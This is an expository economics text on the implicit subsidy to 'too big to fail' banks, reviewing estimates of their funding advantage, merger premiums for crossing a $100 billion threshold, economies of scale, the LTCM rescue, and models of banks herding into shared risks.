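Large companies borrow more cheaply than smaller ones in many industries that nobody expects a government to rescue, because they are more diversified, investors know them better, and their bonds are easier to sell. The Clearing House, a banking trade group, paid for a review by Kroszner that compared the ten largest firms with the rest in each of ten industries from 2007 to mid-2013. The large firms' advantage was 35 basis points in banking and averaged 36 across all ten industries, with a range from 5 for utilities to 84 for energy.

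Kroszner offers this comparison as a rough first pass that doesn't adjust for differences in risk, so it does not rule out a subsidy. Large banks may be riskier than small ones in ways that large energy firms are not, and a guarantee could be keeping that extra risk from showing up in their borrowing costs.

He recommends measuring the gap between large and small firms in banking and subtracting the same gap in other industries, with controls for risk. Acharya and colleagues did something close to this and still found a substantial extra advantage in finance, strongest among banks. But their headline figures of 30 basis points and $30 billion come from comparing financial firms only with each other, so they include some savings that any very large company would get.

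Estimates of the guarantee's value depend on which firms are compared. Siegert and Willison report that Santos (2014) found a funding advantage of 41 basis points for the five largest American banks between 1985 and 2009, and an even bigger one for large companies outside finance. When he compared only firms with similar ratings, the banks' advantage was larger, by 16 basis points among A-rated firms and 92 among AA-rated ones. The wide gap between neighbouring grades suggests the estimates are fragile, but both point to an additional advantage for large banks.

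Big banks' bonds are also easier to sell than those of smaller banks. Kroszner found that in 2010 and 2011, the most actively traded bonds of the eight American banks on the international list of systemically important banks typically had 89 trades a month of over $1 million, while those of the smaller banks he studied typically had one. Investors accept a lower yield on a bond they can sell quickly, and a study that doesn't fully adjust for this will count the difference in yield as part of the guarantee.

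The formula is also a reason to be wary of the larger estimates. In Elliott's example, a bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, lenders would lose 40 percent, and a rescue is 75 percent likely. The saving is 30 basis points, the same as the 1990–2012 average from Acharya and colleagues. But he notes that such a bank would normally have a junk rating, well below the average for the largest banks. Either lenders were charging much more than their expected losses, which is likely in a crisis, or part of the 30 basis points came from something other than the guarantee.

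A few bad years also account for much of the total. At $30 billion a year for 23 years, the subsidy comes to about $690 billion, and more than a fifth of that came in 2009. That peak is the relevant number for a finance ministry worried about the next crisis, but the years when banks were borrowing and expanding matter more for judging how the guarantee affected their behaviour. The subsidy was small in the years just before 2008, though that offers little reassurance about its effect on banks. Before mid-2007, insurance against default by the biggest American banks was very cheap, and its price was nearly identical for all of them. Kroszner thinks investors may have seen little risk in any of these banks, but he accepts that a strong belief in rescue would have produced the same prices.

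He has better evidence for doubting that a large advantage lasted. At the end of 2012 the FDIC stopped giving unlimited insurance to the accounts that businesses use for payrolls and daily expenses. If depositors had thought only big banks were safe, they should have moved their money there. Instead, these deposits grew by about 6 percent at small banks and hardly changed at the largest.

Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, also doubted in 2014 that a large advantage had lasted. Congress had asked it only about borrowing costs. Elliott argues that the relevant figure for competition is the advantage minus the cost of rules that apply only to the largest banks, and he puts the cost of the new rules at up to 24 basis points. Such costs were small before the crisis, so he considers it virtually certain that the big banks had a net advantage then.

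### Who kept the saving?

Stephen Hester, the chief executive of RBS, told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that some of the subsidy "could have fed through to lots of places", including bonuses and the price of loans. Sowerbutts and Zimmerman, in *Who benefits from the implicit subsidy to ‘too big to fail’ banks?*, try to work out where the subsidy went. They reason that a cheaper input benefits whoever faces the least competition.

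New lenders should gain little, because if they expect a rescue, they compete to lend to the bank and accept a lower rate, which passes the benefit to the bank. Customers gain if banks compete for them, but Sowerbutts and Zimmerman doubt that British high-street banks competed hard enough to pass much on. Some risky borrowers may have got loans they would otherwise have been refused. Staff with scarce skills can bargain for a share, and shareholders keep whatever is left.

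They conclude that most of the benefit probably went to senior staff and shareholders, though they admit the evidence is thin. Bell and Van Reenen found that finance workers received almost three-quarters of the pay gains of Britain's top-earning tenth between 1998 and 2008, although they made up only 12 percent of that group. But finance pay could have risen for many other reasons, and nobody had measured how much of the rise came from the guarantee.

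The argument about lenders applies only to those who lend when a rescue is already expected. People who bought a bank's bonds before the crisis, at a spread that reflected a modest chance of rescue, received a windfall when the guarantee became more likely and more valuable. According to Siegert and Willison, Tsesmelidakis and Merton estimated that shareholders captured roughly a third of the subsidy during the crisis. Their method assigns the rest to holders of the banks' debt. They could not tell how much of the shareholders' portion was passed on to staff or customers.

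Part of what the guarantee costs the public is a loss that benefits nobody, rather than a transfer to shareholders. In the earlier example of the bad gamble, the public lost $2 million more on average than the shareholders gained, which was the average loss on the gamble itself. Siegert and Willison make the same distinction in general terms. Most studies of borrowing costs estimate the saving at an average level of risk, so they can't measure how much was lost because the guarantee led banks to take more risk.

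## Did banks grow in order to become too big to fail?

Large banks gained from the expectation of a rescue, and by the 1990s their managers almost certainly knew about it. There is much less evidence that banks grew for that reason. The best-known study finds that banks paid extra for mergers that took them past $100 billion in assets, but this result is based on eight deals, and banks had several other reasons to grow.

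### Benefit, knowledge and motive

People who say that banks "wanted to be too big to fail" usually conflate three claims: that banks benefited from their size, that they knew it, and that they grew because of it.

If a large bank borrows at a lower rate than its risk would justify, that is enough to show that it benefits from the guarantee, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Most estimates indicate some saving of this kind, though economists disagree about how much.

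Managers of the biggest American banks had plenty of information suggesting that the government would protect the largest banks. In testimony in 1984, the Comptroller all but named eleven protected banks. Moody's, a rating agency, told investors in 1999 that governments in developed countries were "very likely" to go on supporting their largest banks, as Brewer and Jagtiani (2011) note in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*. They also point out that in O'Hara and Shaw's study of share prices after the Comptroller's testimony, shares in banks just below the cutoff suffered most. This gave those banks' managers a new reason to want to be bigger.

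An incentive to become too big to fail does not prove that a bank grew for that reason, since a bank that grows because customers like it ends up with the same cheap borrowing. Showing motive requires evidence that the guarantee changed the bank's choices, for example by leading it to pay more for a merger or choose a different partner. Board papers and merger memos would be the most direct evidence, but economists have mostly had to infer motives from prices.

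### What banks paid to cross $100 billion

Brewer and Jagtiani examined the prices banks paid in mergers for evidence that banks grew in order to become too big to fail. Suppose a bank with $70 billion of assets can buy one with $40 billion, and lenders treat any bank above $100 billion as protected. If the merged bank has $60 billion of uninsured debt and the protection lowers its interest rate on that debt by 20 basis points, it saves $120 million a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, a permanent saving of that size is worth $1.2 billion today, so the buyer could pay up to that much more for the target than it would otherwise be worth.

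How much of this gain the buyer pays to the target's shareholders depends on competition. If several banks near the too-big-to-fail threshold want the same target, they will bid away most of the gain, but a buyer with several suitable targets can keep most of it. A buyer already above the threshold gains no new protection, so it should pay nothing extra.

Brewer and Jagtiani tested this on 406 mergers between publicly traded American banking companies, announced from 1991 to 2004. They measured the premium, the amount by which the offer exceeded the target's market value a few days or weeks before the announcement. They compared the premiums in mergers that took two smaller banks past $100 billion with those in the rest, adjusting for factors such as each bank's risk, profitability and growth, the target's location, and the year.

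Eight deals crossed the size threshold. In 1991, Chemical Banking bought Manufacturers Hanover and NCNB bought C&S/Sovran. In 1995, First Union made an offer for First Fidelity, NBD for First Chicago, and Wells Fargo for First Interstate. In 1998, Washington Mutual bought H.F. Ahmanson and Norwest bought Wells Fargo. Firstar's purchase of U.S. Bancorp followed in 2000.

The table gives Brewer and Jagtiani's unadjusted averages. The premiums are relative to the target's share price five trading days before the announcement. The last three columns show how share prices moved from the day before the announcement to the day after, beyond what overall market movements would explain.

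| Merger | Deals | Premium | Target's shares | Buyer's shares | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the merged bank past $100 billion | 8 | 36% | +14.9% | −0.2% | +5.6% |
| Buyer already past it, target not | 30 | 23% | +10.6% | −2.0% | −0.4% |
| Both already past it | 6 | 15% | +10.7% | −1.7% | +1.7% |
| Neither past it, even together | the rest | 29% | +13.7% | −2.0% | +0.4% |

With the adjustments, crossing the size threshold added about 19 percentage points to the premium. Brewer and Jagtiani estimate that the eight buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in total, and up to about $24 billion if the premium is measured over a different number of days. They consider this a minimum because it counts only what the targets' shareholders received. The buyers' shareholders and lenders presumably gained too, and investors may have bid up the price of likely targets long before any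 offer.

Share prices help rule out the objection that the buyers simply overpaid. A buyer's shares usually fall when it announces a merger, by about 2 percent in this sample, but they hardly moved in the eight deals. After adjustment, the combined value of buyer and target rose by about 5 percentage points more than in ordinary mergers. Bond investors seem to have approved as well. Across 172 bond issues, spreads on the buyers' new bonds were about 0.18 percentage points lower after a merger that took the buyer over the line, and no lower after a merger by a bank already above it.

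### Eight deals and an unofficial threshold

The group has only eight deals, so a single unusual one can produce the result. Premiums ranged from slightly below zero to 89 percent. Without the 89 percent deal, the group's average falls from 36 to just under 29 percent, about the same as for ordinary mergers. These are raw averages, so the comparison doesn't overturn the adjusted estimate, but it shows how little data the estimate is based on.

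The adjusted estimate is fragile too. The 19-point effect is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would still produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. The effect applies to deals in which one bank bought a clearly smaller one. When two banks of similar size merged to cross the size threshold, the premium was no higher than in other mergers of equals. And when Brewer and Jagtiani defined the protected group as the eleven largest banks instead, the effect shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

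The results in dollars look statistically stronger but are harder to interpret. The targets in the eight deals were about twenty times as large as those in ordinary mergers, so even a normal percentage premium would be a large sum. Mergers between two banks already above $100 billion also show a large extra premium in dollars, although neither bank could gain too-big-to-fail status from the deal. Brewer and Jagtiani attribute this to sheer size, which probably also inflated the figure for the eight deals.

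The higher of the two totals can't be right as it stands, because it slightly exceeds the entire premium the eight buyers paid over market price. That would mean they would have paid no premium without the guarantee, even though ordinary buyers were paying 29 percent.

The lower total, about $1.9 billion a deal, is easier to believe. The merged banks had average assets of about $136 billion. If uninsured debt funded half of those assets, a permanent saving of a little under 30 basis points would be worth that much at a 10 percent discount rate. That saving is towards the top of the range of most estimates for normal times, and the buyers would have had to give the entire gain to the sellers.

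Nobody announced a threshold of $100 billion. Brewer and Jagtiani chose it because it fitted what buyers paid. They also tried $150 billion, $200 billion and several cutoffs based on market value, and trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. The figure does have some support from work they cite by Schmid and Walter, who found that financial conglomerates generally trade at a discount to specialised firms, but that those with more than $100 billion of assets trade at a premium.

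That premium could reflect many advantages other than a rescue. Brewer and Jagtiani note that $100 billion was also a good dividing line between regional and national banks. A bank that crossed it often gained a nationwide business, more market power and more political influence, and might have paid extra for any of these. They accept that the premium may partly reflect the last two, and an earlier version of their paper (2007) had a more cautious title, which included "other benefits" among the things banks might be paying for.

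The buyers' later behavior also fits badly with the idea that they mainly wanted to reach the line. NCNB crossed it in 1991 and became NationsBank. It made seven more purchases in the sample by the end of 1997, and in 1998 it combined with BankAmerica, which had bought what was left of Continental Illinois in 1994. In the percentage figures, the premium did not persist above the line, as it should have if each further purchase had made a rescue more certain and so added protection.

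### Very large mergers, and the mergers of the 1980s

Other studies find that investors liked mergers that produced giant banks. Kane (2000), in *Incentives for Banking Megamergers*, examined deals between 1991 and 1998 that made one of the twelve largest American banks much larger. When a buyer announces a merger, its share price normally stays flat or falls, but these buyers' shares rose. Kane suspected that the banks hoped to become so large and complex that regulators would have to use the systemic-risk exception in the 1991 law.

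There are two problems with taking this as proof. First, in Brewer and Jagtiani's figures, the shares of buyers already above $100 billion fell by about 2 percent, as other buyers' shares did. Many of those purchases were too small to be included in Kane's sample, so his result evidently depends on which deals are counted. Second, Kane also found that giant banks gained more value when they took over a competitor in their own state. The chance of a rescue should not depend on where the new branches are, but a local takeover removes a rival and lets the buyer close duplicate branches. Investors were therefore paying at least partly for something other than a rescue.

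Penas and Unal (2004), in *Gains in bank mergers*, studied bondholders, who should care more about a rescue than shareholders do. They found that the merging banks' bonds rose in value around the announcement and that the buyers borrowed more cheaply afterwards. Spreads changed little for small buyers and for those that already had at least 2 percent of the industry's assets ($77 billion in 1991 and $142 billion in 1998). They fell significantly for buyers in between, which had the most to gain from reaching that size.

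One would expect this if lenders believed in a size threshold. But a mid-sized bank may also gain the most from spreading its loans over more regions and industries, and Penas and Unal list diversification alongside too-big-to-fail status as a main source of the bondholders' gains. Their finding also gives Brewer and Jagtiani's less independent support than it appears to, because both studies used the same bond data. Bondholders don't decide on mergers, so their gains show that crossing the threshold was worth something, but not whether managers merged for that reason.

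Evidence from the 1980s suggests that banks did not merge to exploit the government safety net. Benston, Hunter and Wall (1995), in *Motivations for Bank Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied the prices bid in 302 mergers of the early to mid-1980s. They reasoned that a bank trying to exploit government protection would pay more for a target that increased its risk or made it too big to fail, while a bank trying to steady its earnings would pay more for a target that reduced its risk. The prices fitted the second motive and not the first. *Bank merger motivations* (1989), a review published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, also concluded that banks merged mainly to diversify.

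These results are better evidence about banks in general than about very large ones, because few buyers in the early 1980s could have reached the top eleven through a single merger. Brewer and Jagtiani adapted the same model for the 1990s and also found that the largest banks preferred diversification. When both banks were above $100 billion, the buyer paid less if the target's profits tended to rise and fall with its own. A buyer that wanted to shift as much risk as possible to the government would have preferred such a target.

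### The end of limits on interstate banking

American banks had been small partly because the law restricted where they could expand. A 1927 act limited national banks' branches to what state law allowed, and from 1956 a banking group could buy a bank in another state only if that state permitted it. Maine became the first state to permit this in 1975, and by the late 1980s forty-one states had passed such laws. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed most of the remaining barriers. It let banking groups buy banks in any state from September 1995, and let banks in different states merge from June 1997.

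Mergers became more frequent as the barriers fell. Brewer, Jackson and colleagues, in *The price of bank mergers in the 1990s*, report an average of 345 mergers a year in the 1980s and about 510 a year between 1990 and 1998. The ten largest banks' share of domestic deposits rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 1998.

Very few of these mergers could have had anything to do with becoming too big to fail. The median target in Brewer and Jagtiani's sample had $1.3 billion of assets, and the sample excludes banks without publicly traded shares, which are usually even smaller. Something else must have driven most of the consolidation, and the obvious candidate is the new freedom to cross state lines.

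The old rules also affected the prices that economists use to infer motives. Southeastern states let banks from the region buy each other and generally kept outsiders away. Before Riegle-Neal, buyers paid more for banks there than elsewhere, probably because those banks were sheltered from competition. Afterwards the difference disappeared. NCNB and First Union, two of the eight buyers that crossed $100 billion, were both based in this protected region, in Charlotte, North Carolina. Brewer and Jagtiani adjust for the target's region and for the year, but having only eight deals limits how well any adjustment can separate one influence from another.

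Deregulation may have started the growth of the largest banks, and the implicit guarantee may then have sped it up. Andrew Haldane, in *On being the right size*, argues that financial liberalisation drove this growth, and that the banks' size then led lenders to expect state support. That expectation lowered the banks' borrowing costs, which in his account encouraged them to expand further and made a rescue even more likely.

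### Economies of scale

Banks may also have grown because large banks are cheaper to run. A bank has economies of scale if producing 10 percent more loans and services raises its costs by less than 10 percent. Computer systems, for example, cost little more to run for twice as many customers, and a bigger loan book is better diversified. For years, however, researchers could not find such savings in banks above a modest size. If growth didn't lower costs, government protection was a plausible reason for big banks to keep growing.

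Hughes and Mester (2013), in *Who Said Large Banks Don't Experience Scale Economies?*, argue that the earlier studies missed the savings because they ignored how banks respond to being larger. A larger bank can diversify its loans better, which lowers its risk. It may then lend at higher interest rates to riskier borrowers, who take more work to check and monitor. This makes its costs rise in step with its output, so a model that includes only cost and output shows no saving.

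Using the older type of model on American data for 2003, they found that 10 percent more output raised costs by 10.7 percent. When they allowed for the bank's choice of risk, the increase was only 8.5 percent. The savings were greatest at the largest banks. In 2007, 10 percent more output raised costs by 7.5 percent at banks with more than $100 billion of assets, compared with 8.7 percent at banks with $2 billion to $10 billion.

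The savings could still have come from cheap borrowing, since interest is a bank's largest cost in many years. Davies and Tracey (2014), in *Too Big to Be Efficient?*, found this for a sample of large banks. A standard model showed economies of scale, but these disappeared when they replaced the interest rate each bank paid with an estimate of what it would have paid without any prospect of support. The economies of scale also disappeared when they estimated the model only on banks unlikely to be too big to fail.

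Hughes and Mester (2015), in *The Future of Large, Internationally Active Banks*, object that in the first of these tests Davies and Tracey changed the price of debt but kept the banks' actual spending. A bank facing more expensive debt would have borrowed less and organised itself differently, so its total costs would also have changed. Hughes and Mester instead estimated their model with actual prices, then calculated what the largest banks' savings would be if they paid the same for funds as a typical smaller bank. The estimated savings were almost unchanged.

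That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Davies and Tracey's second test. Hughes and Mester ran a similar test and got the opposite result. They estimated the model without any bank above $100 billion, then used it to predict costs at the banks they had left out. The predicted savings were nearly the same as before. However, the curve was fitted to smaller banks and may not hold for banks many times larger.

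The disagreement probably arises mostly because some models account for a bank's choice of risk and others don't. Hughes and Mester report that Dijkstra, who did account for it, found large savings at European banks too. Wheelock and Wilson (2018), in *The evolution of scale economies in US banking*, used a quite different method that assumed no particular formula for costs, and found that most of the ten largest American banking groups still had economies of scale in both 2006 and 2015. On balance, large banks probably had some real cost advantage, though its size is uncertain.

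Neither result would show whether banks grew in order to become too big to fail. If Hughes and Mester are right, growth made business sense without a guarantee, but a bank could have wanted both the efficiency and the protection. If Davies and Tracey are right, the savings came from the guarantee, but managers may have noticed only that average costs fell as the bank grew. They could have pursued lower costs for years without asking how much of the savings came from better computers and how much from the government.

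### Managers' pay and ambition

Managers may want a bigger bank even when a smaller one would be better for its owners. Brewer and colleagues mention that managers may pursue mergers for higher salaries, perks and prestige, which would also lead to high prices. Share reactions give this idea some support, since managers kept buying banks in the 1990s even though the buyer's shares fell by about 2 percent in an ordinary merger.

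In 2012 Phil Purcell, a former chief executive of the investment bank Morgan Stanley, wrote that splitting the biggest banks into separate businesses would at least double their value to shareholders. If he was roughly right, something other than shareholders' interests was keeping the banks together. But his estimate looks far too high, given the evidence that size brings real savings.

At least one bank clearly wanted to grow before the guarantee existed. Continental Illinois set out in the mid-1970s to become one of the country's biggest business lenders, years before anyone in Congress spoke of banks that were too big to fail.

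But the motives of ambition and the guarantee are hard to separate. Sowerbutts and Zimmerman concluded that senior staff probably received much of the subsidy. If so, even a manager who wanted only a higher salary would have responded to the guarantee, because it helped pay that salary. Ambition also explains the eight deals less well than it explains mergers in general, because the buyers' shareholders lost almost nothing in the eight deals.

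### When the official label began to carry costs

Until 2010, a bank that became too big to fail gained protection at little extra cost. The Dodd-Frank Act, an American law passed that year, imposed stricter rules on banking groups with more than $50 billion of assets. It also allowed regulators to bring other financial firms under similar supervision if their failure would threaten the system. The biggest international banks also had to hold extra capital. How firms reacted to these requirements might show how much they valued being too big to fail.

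Acharya and colleagues note that the insurer MetLife sued the government to escape being officially labelled "systemically important" and won, and that General Electric, an industrial company with a large lending business, reorganised and shrank to avoid the new rules. For these two firms, the burdens of the label evidently outweighed any benefit they expected from it.

A firm can shed the label and keep the guarantee, because the label is a legal category and the guarantee depends on what lenders believe. MetLife and General Electric may therefore still have valued a guarantee. A firm would profit most if lenders expected a rescue and regulators didn't apply the rules. MetLife's lawsuit is equally consistent with wanting that outcome and with believing that the firm had never needed protection. General Electric gave up more, because it became smaller. Neither company was mainly a bank, so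 their choices are a poor guide to what a bank would do.

If regulators measure a bank's importance on a fixed date, the bank can also cut back the measured activities shortly before that date and restore them afterwards. It would then face lighter regulation without being any easier to close, and its lenders would have as much reason as before to expect a rescue.

Acharya and colleagues cite Dewenter and Riddick (2018), who found some evidence that share prices rose when firms were officially designated as systemically important. Shareholders may have thought that being on a public list made a rescue more certain, and that this was worth more than the cost of the rules. They may also have been relieved that the rules were milder than expected. In either case, shareholders' reaction to a label the government imposed is weak evidence of why the firms had grown.

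JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, is a more direct test because it could have become smaller. In January 2015 analysts at Goldman Sachs argued that a proposed capital surcharge had made size a disadvantage. They said it would leave JPMorgan with a capital requirement one to two percentage points higher than those of comparable banks, and that splitting the bank up might raise its value, even though its businesses earned an extra $6 billion to $7 billion from being together. Marianne Lake, the bank's chief financial officer, rejected the argument, saying that "scale has always defined the winner in banking" and putting the cost savings at about $18 billion.

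Lake was not neutral, but Hughes and Mester calculate from their own model that a bank of that size would save $14 billion to $19 billion. If they are right, JPMorgan had good reason not to break up even without a guarantee. But staying whole also let it keep the guarantee, so its decision doesn't show that the guarantee was worthless to it.

### Growth without a plan

Giant banks that all benefit from a guarantee could have emerged even if nobody had aimed for that outcome. Suppose 1,024 banks start out equal, and each year a random half of them grow by a fifth while the others stay the same size. After ten years, one bank will typically have grown every year and be about six times its original size, and about 56 will be more than four times theirs. Someone who studied only those 56 might look for the strategy that made them large, even though they grew by chance.

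Suppose lenders begin to expect a rescue for any bank above a certain size, so large banks can borrow at 5.0 percent while smaller banks still pay 5.2. Every bank makes any loan that earns more than its funding costs. A loan that earns 5.1 percent after running costs and expected losses is therefore worth making for a large bank but not for a small one. The large banks then grow faster, even if their managers never think about a rescue.

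Rescues also affect which banks survive. The authorities close or sell a small bank that takes a large gamble and loses, but they may keep a large bank open or merge it into an even larger one. During the 2008 crisis, regulators helped JPMorgan take over Bear Stearns and Bank of America take over Merrill Lynch, so the government itself caused some of the largest banks' growth.

All of this would produce large banks with cheap funding, but so would deliberate pursuit of the guarantee. The two explanations differ in what we should see near the size at which a bank becomes too big to fail. A bank that wants that status should be unusually eager to merge just before it reaches the threshold, and less eager afterwards. If growth was unplanned, buyers would have no reason to pay sharply more for a merger that takes them over the threshold. Brewer and Jagtiani looked for such a jump in price and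 found one, but the result is too uncertain to carry much weight alone.

The guarantee probably raised the price of a few mergers in the 1990s and may have been decisive in one or two. But it is unlikely to have been the main reason American banking consolidated. Mergers among thousands of small banks and the end of the interstate limits explain that much better. If banks had been growing to reach a size threshold, regulators could have changed their behaviour by penalising those that crossed it. If large banks instead outgrow the others because their funding is cheap, they will go on doing so, whatever their managers intend, until lenders stop expecting a rescue.

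## Did banks gain protection from their links and shared risks?

Some banks did, and they did not have to be among the largest. A government rescues a bank when letting it fail looks more costly than saving it, and size is only one reason a failure might be costly. A mid-sized bank can be as hard to close as a large one if other firms depend on it, or if many other banks are failing at the same time. There is good evidence that governments are more lenient when banks fail together, but much less evidence that banks arranged their business to take advantage of this.

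### Debts, derivatives and services

The simplest link between banks is one bank's debt to others. Regulators feared that if Continental Illinois failed, small Midwestern banks that kept money there would fail too. A much smaller bank could pose the same danger if enough other banks had lent to it.

Derivatives create links that are harder to see. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Suppose an investment firm promises to pay a bank if interest rates rise, and buys the same promise from a second bank to cover itself. The firm then has almost no exposure to interest rates, and it needs little capital to do this thousands of times. But if it fails, the first bank loses its protection and has to buy it elsewhere, probably while the firm's other customers are trying to do the same.

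A bank may also provide a service that others can't quickly replace, such as processing payments. If rivals needed six months to take over its customers' accounts, a sudden closure could leave companies unable to pay wages, even if no lender lost money. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, suggest that a large retail bank's size matters only indirectly, because closing the bank disrupts payments and credit. They add that governments are also tempted to rescue firms with deep and opaque links to those banks, such as the insurer AIG.

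### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients, that traded with a great deal of borrowed money. *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* reports that LTCM had only about $4.8 billion of its owners' money at the start of 1998. The fund nearly failed after Russia's economy collapsed that August. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York intervened, and fourteen banks kept the fund solvent with private money. At a U.S. House hearing the next year, committee chairman James Leach called the intervention "extraordinary".

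Officials worried about Long-Term Capital Management's links to other financial firms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*, such firms trade heavily with one another, so the failure of one could spread to others.

The banks had a lot to lose, but they still needed the Federal Reserve to bring them together because each had a reason to let the others pay. Suppose each of the fourteen would lose $300 million if the fund collapsed, and a rescue costs $3.5 billion, or $250 million each. All of them gain from a rescue. But if one bank refuses to pay, the others can cover its share for about $269 million each, which is still less than they would lose in a collapse, so every bank would like to be the one that refuses. If three refuse, the remaining eleven would have to pay $318 million each, which is more than they would lose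 in a collapse, so the rescue fails. A central bank can help by getting all the banks to meet.

LTCM's lenders paid for this rescue themselves, so it was not a bailout in the usual sense and gave them no reason to think lending to such funds was risk-free. The rescue does show that a fairly small firm can become very hard to close. The fund probably did not build its links to make itself hard to close, since anyone who trades on that scale with borrowed money needs many lenders and trading partners. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by Congress's auditor, attributes the fund's size and heavy borrowing to weak credit controls at the banks and brokers that dealt with it.

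### Too many to fail

A bank with no important links may still be rescued if it fails at the same time as other banks. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, analyse this with a model of two banks, each of which can lend to either of two industries.

Suppose each bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the government rescues them only if both fail. If one lends to farms and the other to property developers, and the two industries' fortunes are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). Each bank then has a 9 percent chance of failing alone, without a rescue. If both lend to property developers, they fail or survive together.

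| Outcome | Different industries | Same industry |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bank fails | 81% | 90% |
| Only the first fails (no rescue) | 9% | 0% |
| Only the second fails (no rescue) | 9% | 0% |
| Both fail (rescue) | 1% | 10% |

A bank that copies its neighbour is as likely to fail as before, but it can count on help if it does. The average number of failures stays the same, but a double failure becomes ten times as likely. If a single failure costs the economy $5 billion and a double failure costs $50 billion, the expected cost rises from $1.4 billion to $5 billion.

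The government has a reason to treat the failure of both banks differently from the failure of one. When one bank fails, the healthy one can buy its business and run it well. When both fail, the only buyers are outside investors who are less skilled at banking. Suppose a failed bank's business is worth $20 billion to another banker but only $12 billion to an outsider. Selling it to an outsider wastes $8 billion of value. The sale also brings in $12 billion towards repaying insured depositors, which the government would otherwise have to raise at short notice. If raising money that quickly costs the economy an extra 25 cents per dollar, the sale saves $3 billion. That is less than the $8 billion it wastes, so the government prefers to keep both banks open.

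However, a bank also benefits from being the only survivor. It can buy its failed rival for $12 billion, since outsiders would pay no more, and get a business worth $20 billion. A bank deciding whether to copy its neighbour is choosing between a 9 percent chance of an $8 billion gain and an extra 9 percent chance of a rescue. If the rescue leaves its owners with the whole $20 billion business, copying leaves them better off by 0.09 × (20 − 8), or about $1.1 billion on average. If the government takes 70 percent of the shares, the owners keep only $6 billion, so they do better by being different. The two choices are equally good when the government takes 60 percent.

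A government could therefore discourage copying by taking most of the shares in any joint rescue. But Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that owners left with a small stake may stop running the bank well. If they need at least half the shares to keep running it well, the government can't take 60 percent without ruining the business it is trying to save. It could threaten to liquidate both banks instead, but the banks wouldn't believe it because liquidation would cost more than a rescue. This is the commitment problem again, but here it leads banks to take the same risks as each other rather than larger ones.

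The argument depends on owners keeping something after a rescue. The FDIC eventually took all the shares in Continental, and owners who expect the same gain nothing directly from failing alongside other banks. They could still gain through cheaper borrowing if lenders expect to be protected when banks fail together. In Penati and Protopapadakis's (1988) model, as described by Acharya and Yorulmazer, banks therefore crowd into the same markets to attract cheaper deposits.

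Acharya and Yorulmazer's results change when one bank is much larger than the other. The small bank can't afford to buy the large one, so the government may rescue the large bank even when it fails alone. The large bank gains no extra protection from holding the same risks as the small bank, and it wants to be healthy when the small bank fails so that it can buy that bank cheaply. The small bank is rescued only if both fail, so it wants to hold the same risks as the large one. In this model, the hope of a joint rescue mainly affects small banks, which have little chance of becoming too big to fail.

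### Support for everyone at once

Farhi and Tirole reach a similar conclusion by looking at how central banks help in a crisis. Much of this help is untargeted. A cut in interest rates, for example, helps every bank that needs to borrow, but it also lets unworthy projects continue elsewhere in the economy and encourages more risky borrowing later. These side effects are much the same whether three banks are in trouble or thirty, so a central bank will accept them only when many banks need help.

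Suppose there are twenty banks, the side effects of a rate cut cost $40 billion, and each bank in serious trouble costs the economy $5 billion, so the central bank will cut rates if more than eight banks are in trouble. Each bank can earn an extra $100 million a year by replacing long-term debt with cheaper short-term debt. But in one year out of ten, lenders refuse to renew that debt, and a bank that relies on it loses $2 billion unless the central bank acts. Without a rate cut, the loss averages $200 million a year.

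If only three banks borrow short-term, the central bank won't rescue them, and each loses $100 million a year on average. If twelve do, the central bank will rescue them, and every cautious bank gives up $100 million a year without any benefit. Farhi and Tirole conclude that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." They call this collective moral hazard, because each bank's risk-taking makes it safer for the others to do the same.

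Breaking up large banks would not help in their model. If each of the twenty banks were split in half, the same decisions would put forty smaller banks in trouble together, and the central bank would face the same total loss. Farhi and Tirole would instead limit short-term debt. If doing that at every bank is too costly, they would start with the banks the authorities are most tempted to rescue.

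Banks relied heavily on short-term money before the 2008 crisis. In January 2007, Citibank's off-balance-sheet funding vehicles owed short-term debt equal to 77 percent of the bank's equity, and at the Dutch bank ABN Amro the figure was 201 percent. The vehicles had almost no capital of their own and depended on the banks' promises of cash. But Farhi and Tirole note that banks used them to exploit loopholes in capital rules, which would have been profitable even without any prospect of a rescue. They also quote Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, as saying that while the music is playing "you have to get up and dance." The remark fits their model, but a chief executive who only feared losing business to rivals might have said the same.

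### Do banks copy each other?

These theories hold only if governments are more lenient when many banks are in trouble. The evidence for such leniency is fairly strong. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study by Brown and Dinç of failures among large banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. Governments took longer to close or take over a failing bank when the country's other banks were also weak, even after Brown and Dinç adjusted for economic conditions and elections. Hoggarth, Reidhill and Sinclair examined 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002 and found that liquidations were very rare and creditors seldom lost money. By contrast, when a single bank failed, authorities usually looked for a private buyer or investor.

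It is harder to show that this leniency causes banks to herd, or take the same risks as each other. Before the debt crisis of 1982–84, American banks lent heavily to developing countries. Jain and Gupta (1987) found that regional banks followed the lending decisions of 24 large banks, as one would expect if small banks wanted to make sure that if they failed, others would fail too. But the regional banks may have thought that the large ones knew more about Brazil or Mexico. Many of the loans were also syndicated, meaning that several banks shared one loan. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that there was no direct evidence linking rescue policy to herding.

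Later researchers tried to establish whether banks copy one another. If two neighbouring banks both take more risk, either one may have copied the other, or a local boom may have led both to do so. Silva (2019), in *Strategic Liquidity Mismatch and Financial Sector Stability*, addresses this problem by studying banks with foreign owners. Suppose a Dutch group owns a bank in Portugal. The group's policies affect its Portuguese subsidiary but should have no direct effect on the subsidiary's local rivals. If the group takes more risk and the rivals then do too, they are probably copying the subsidiary, although a boom that reached both countries could produce the same pattern.

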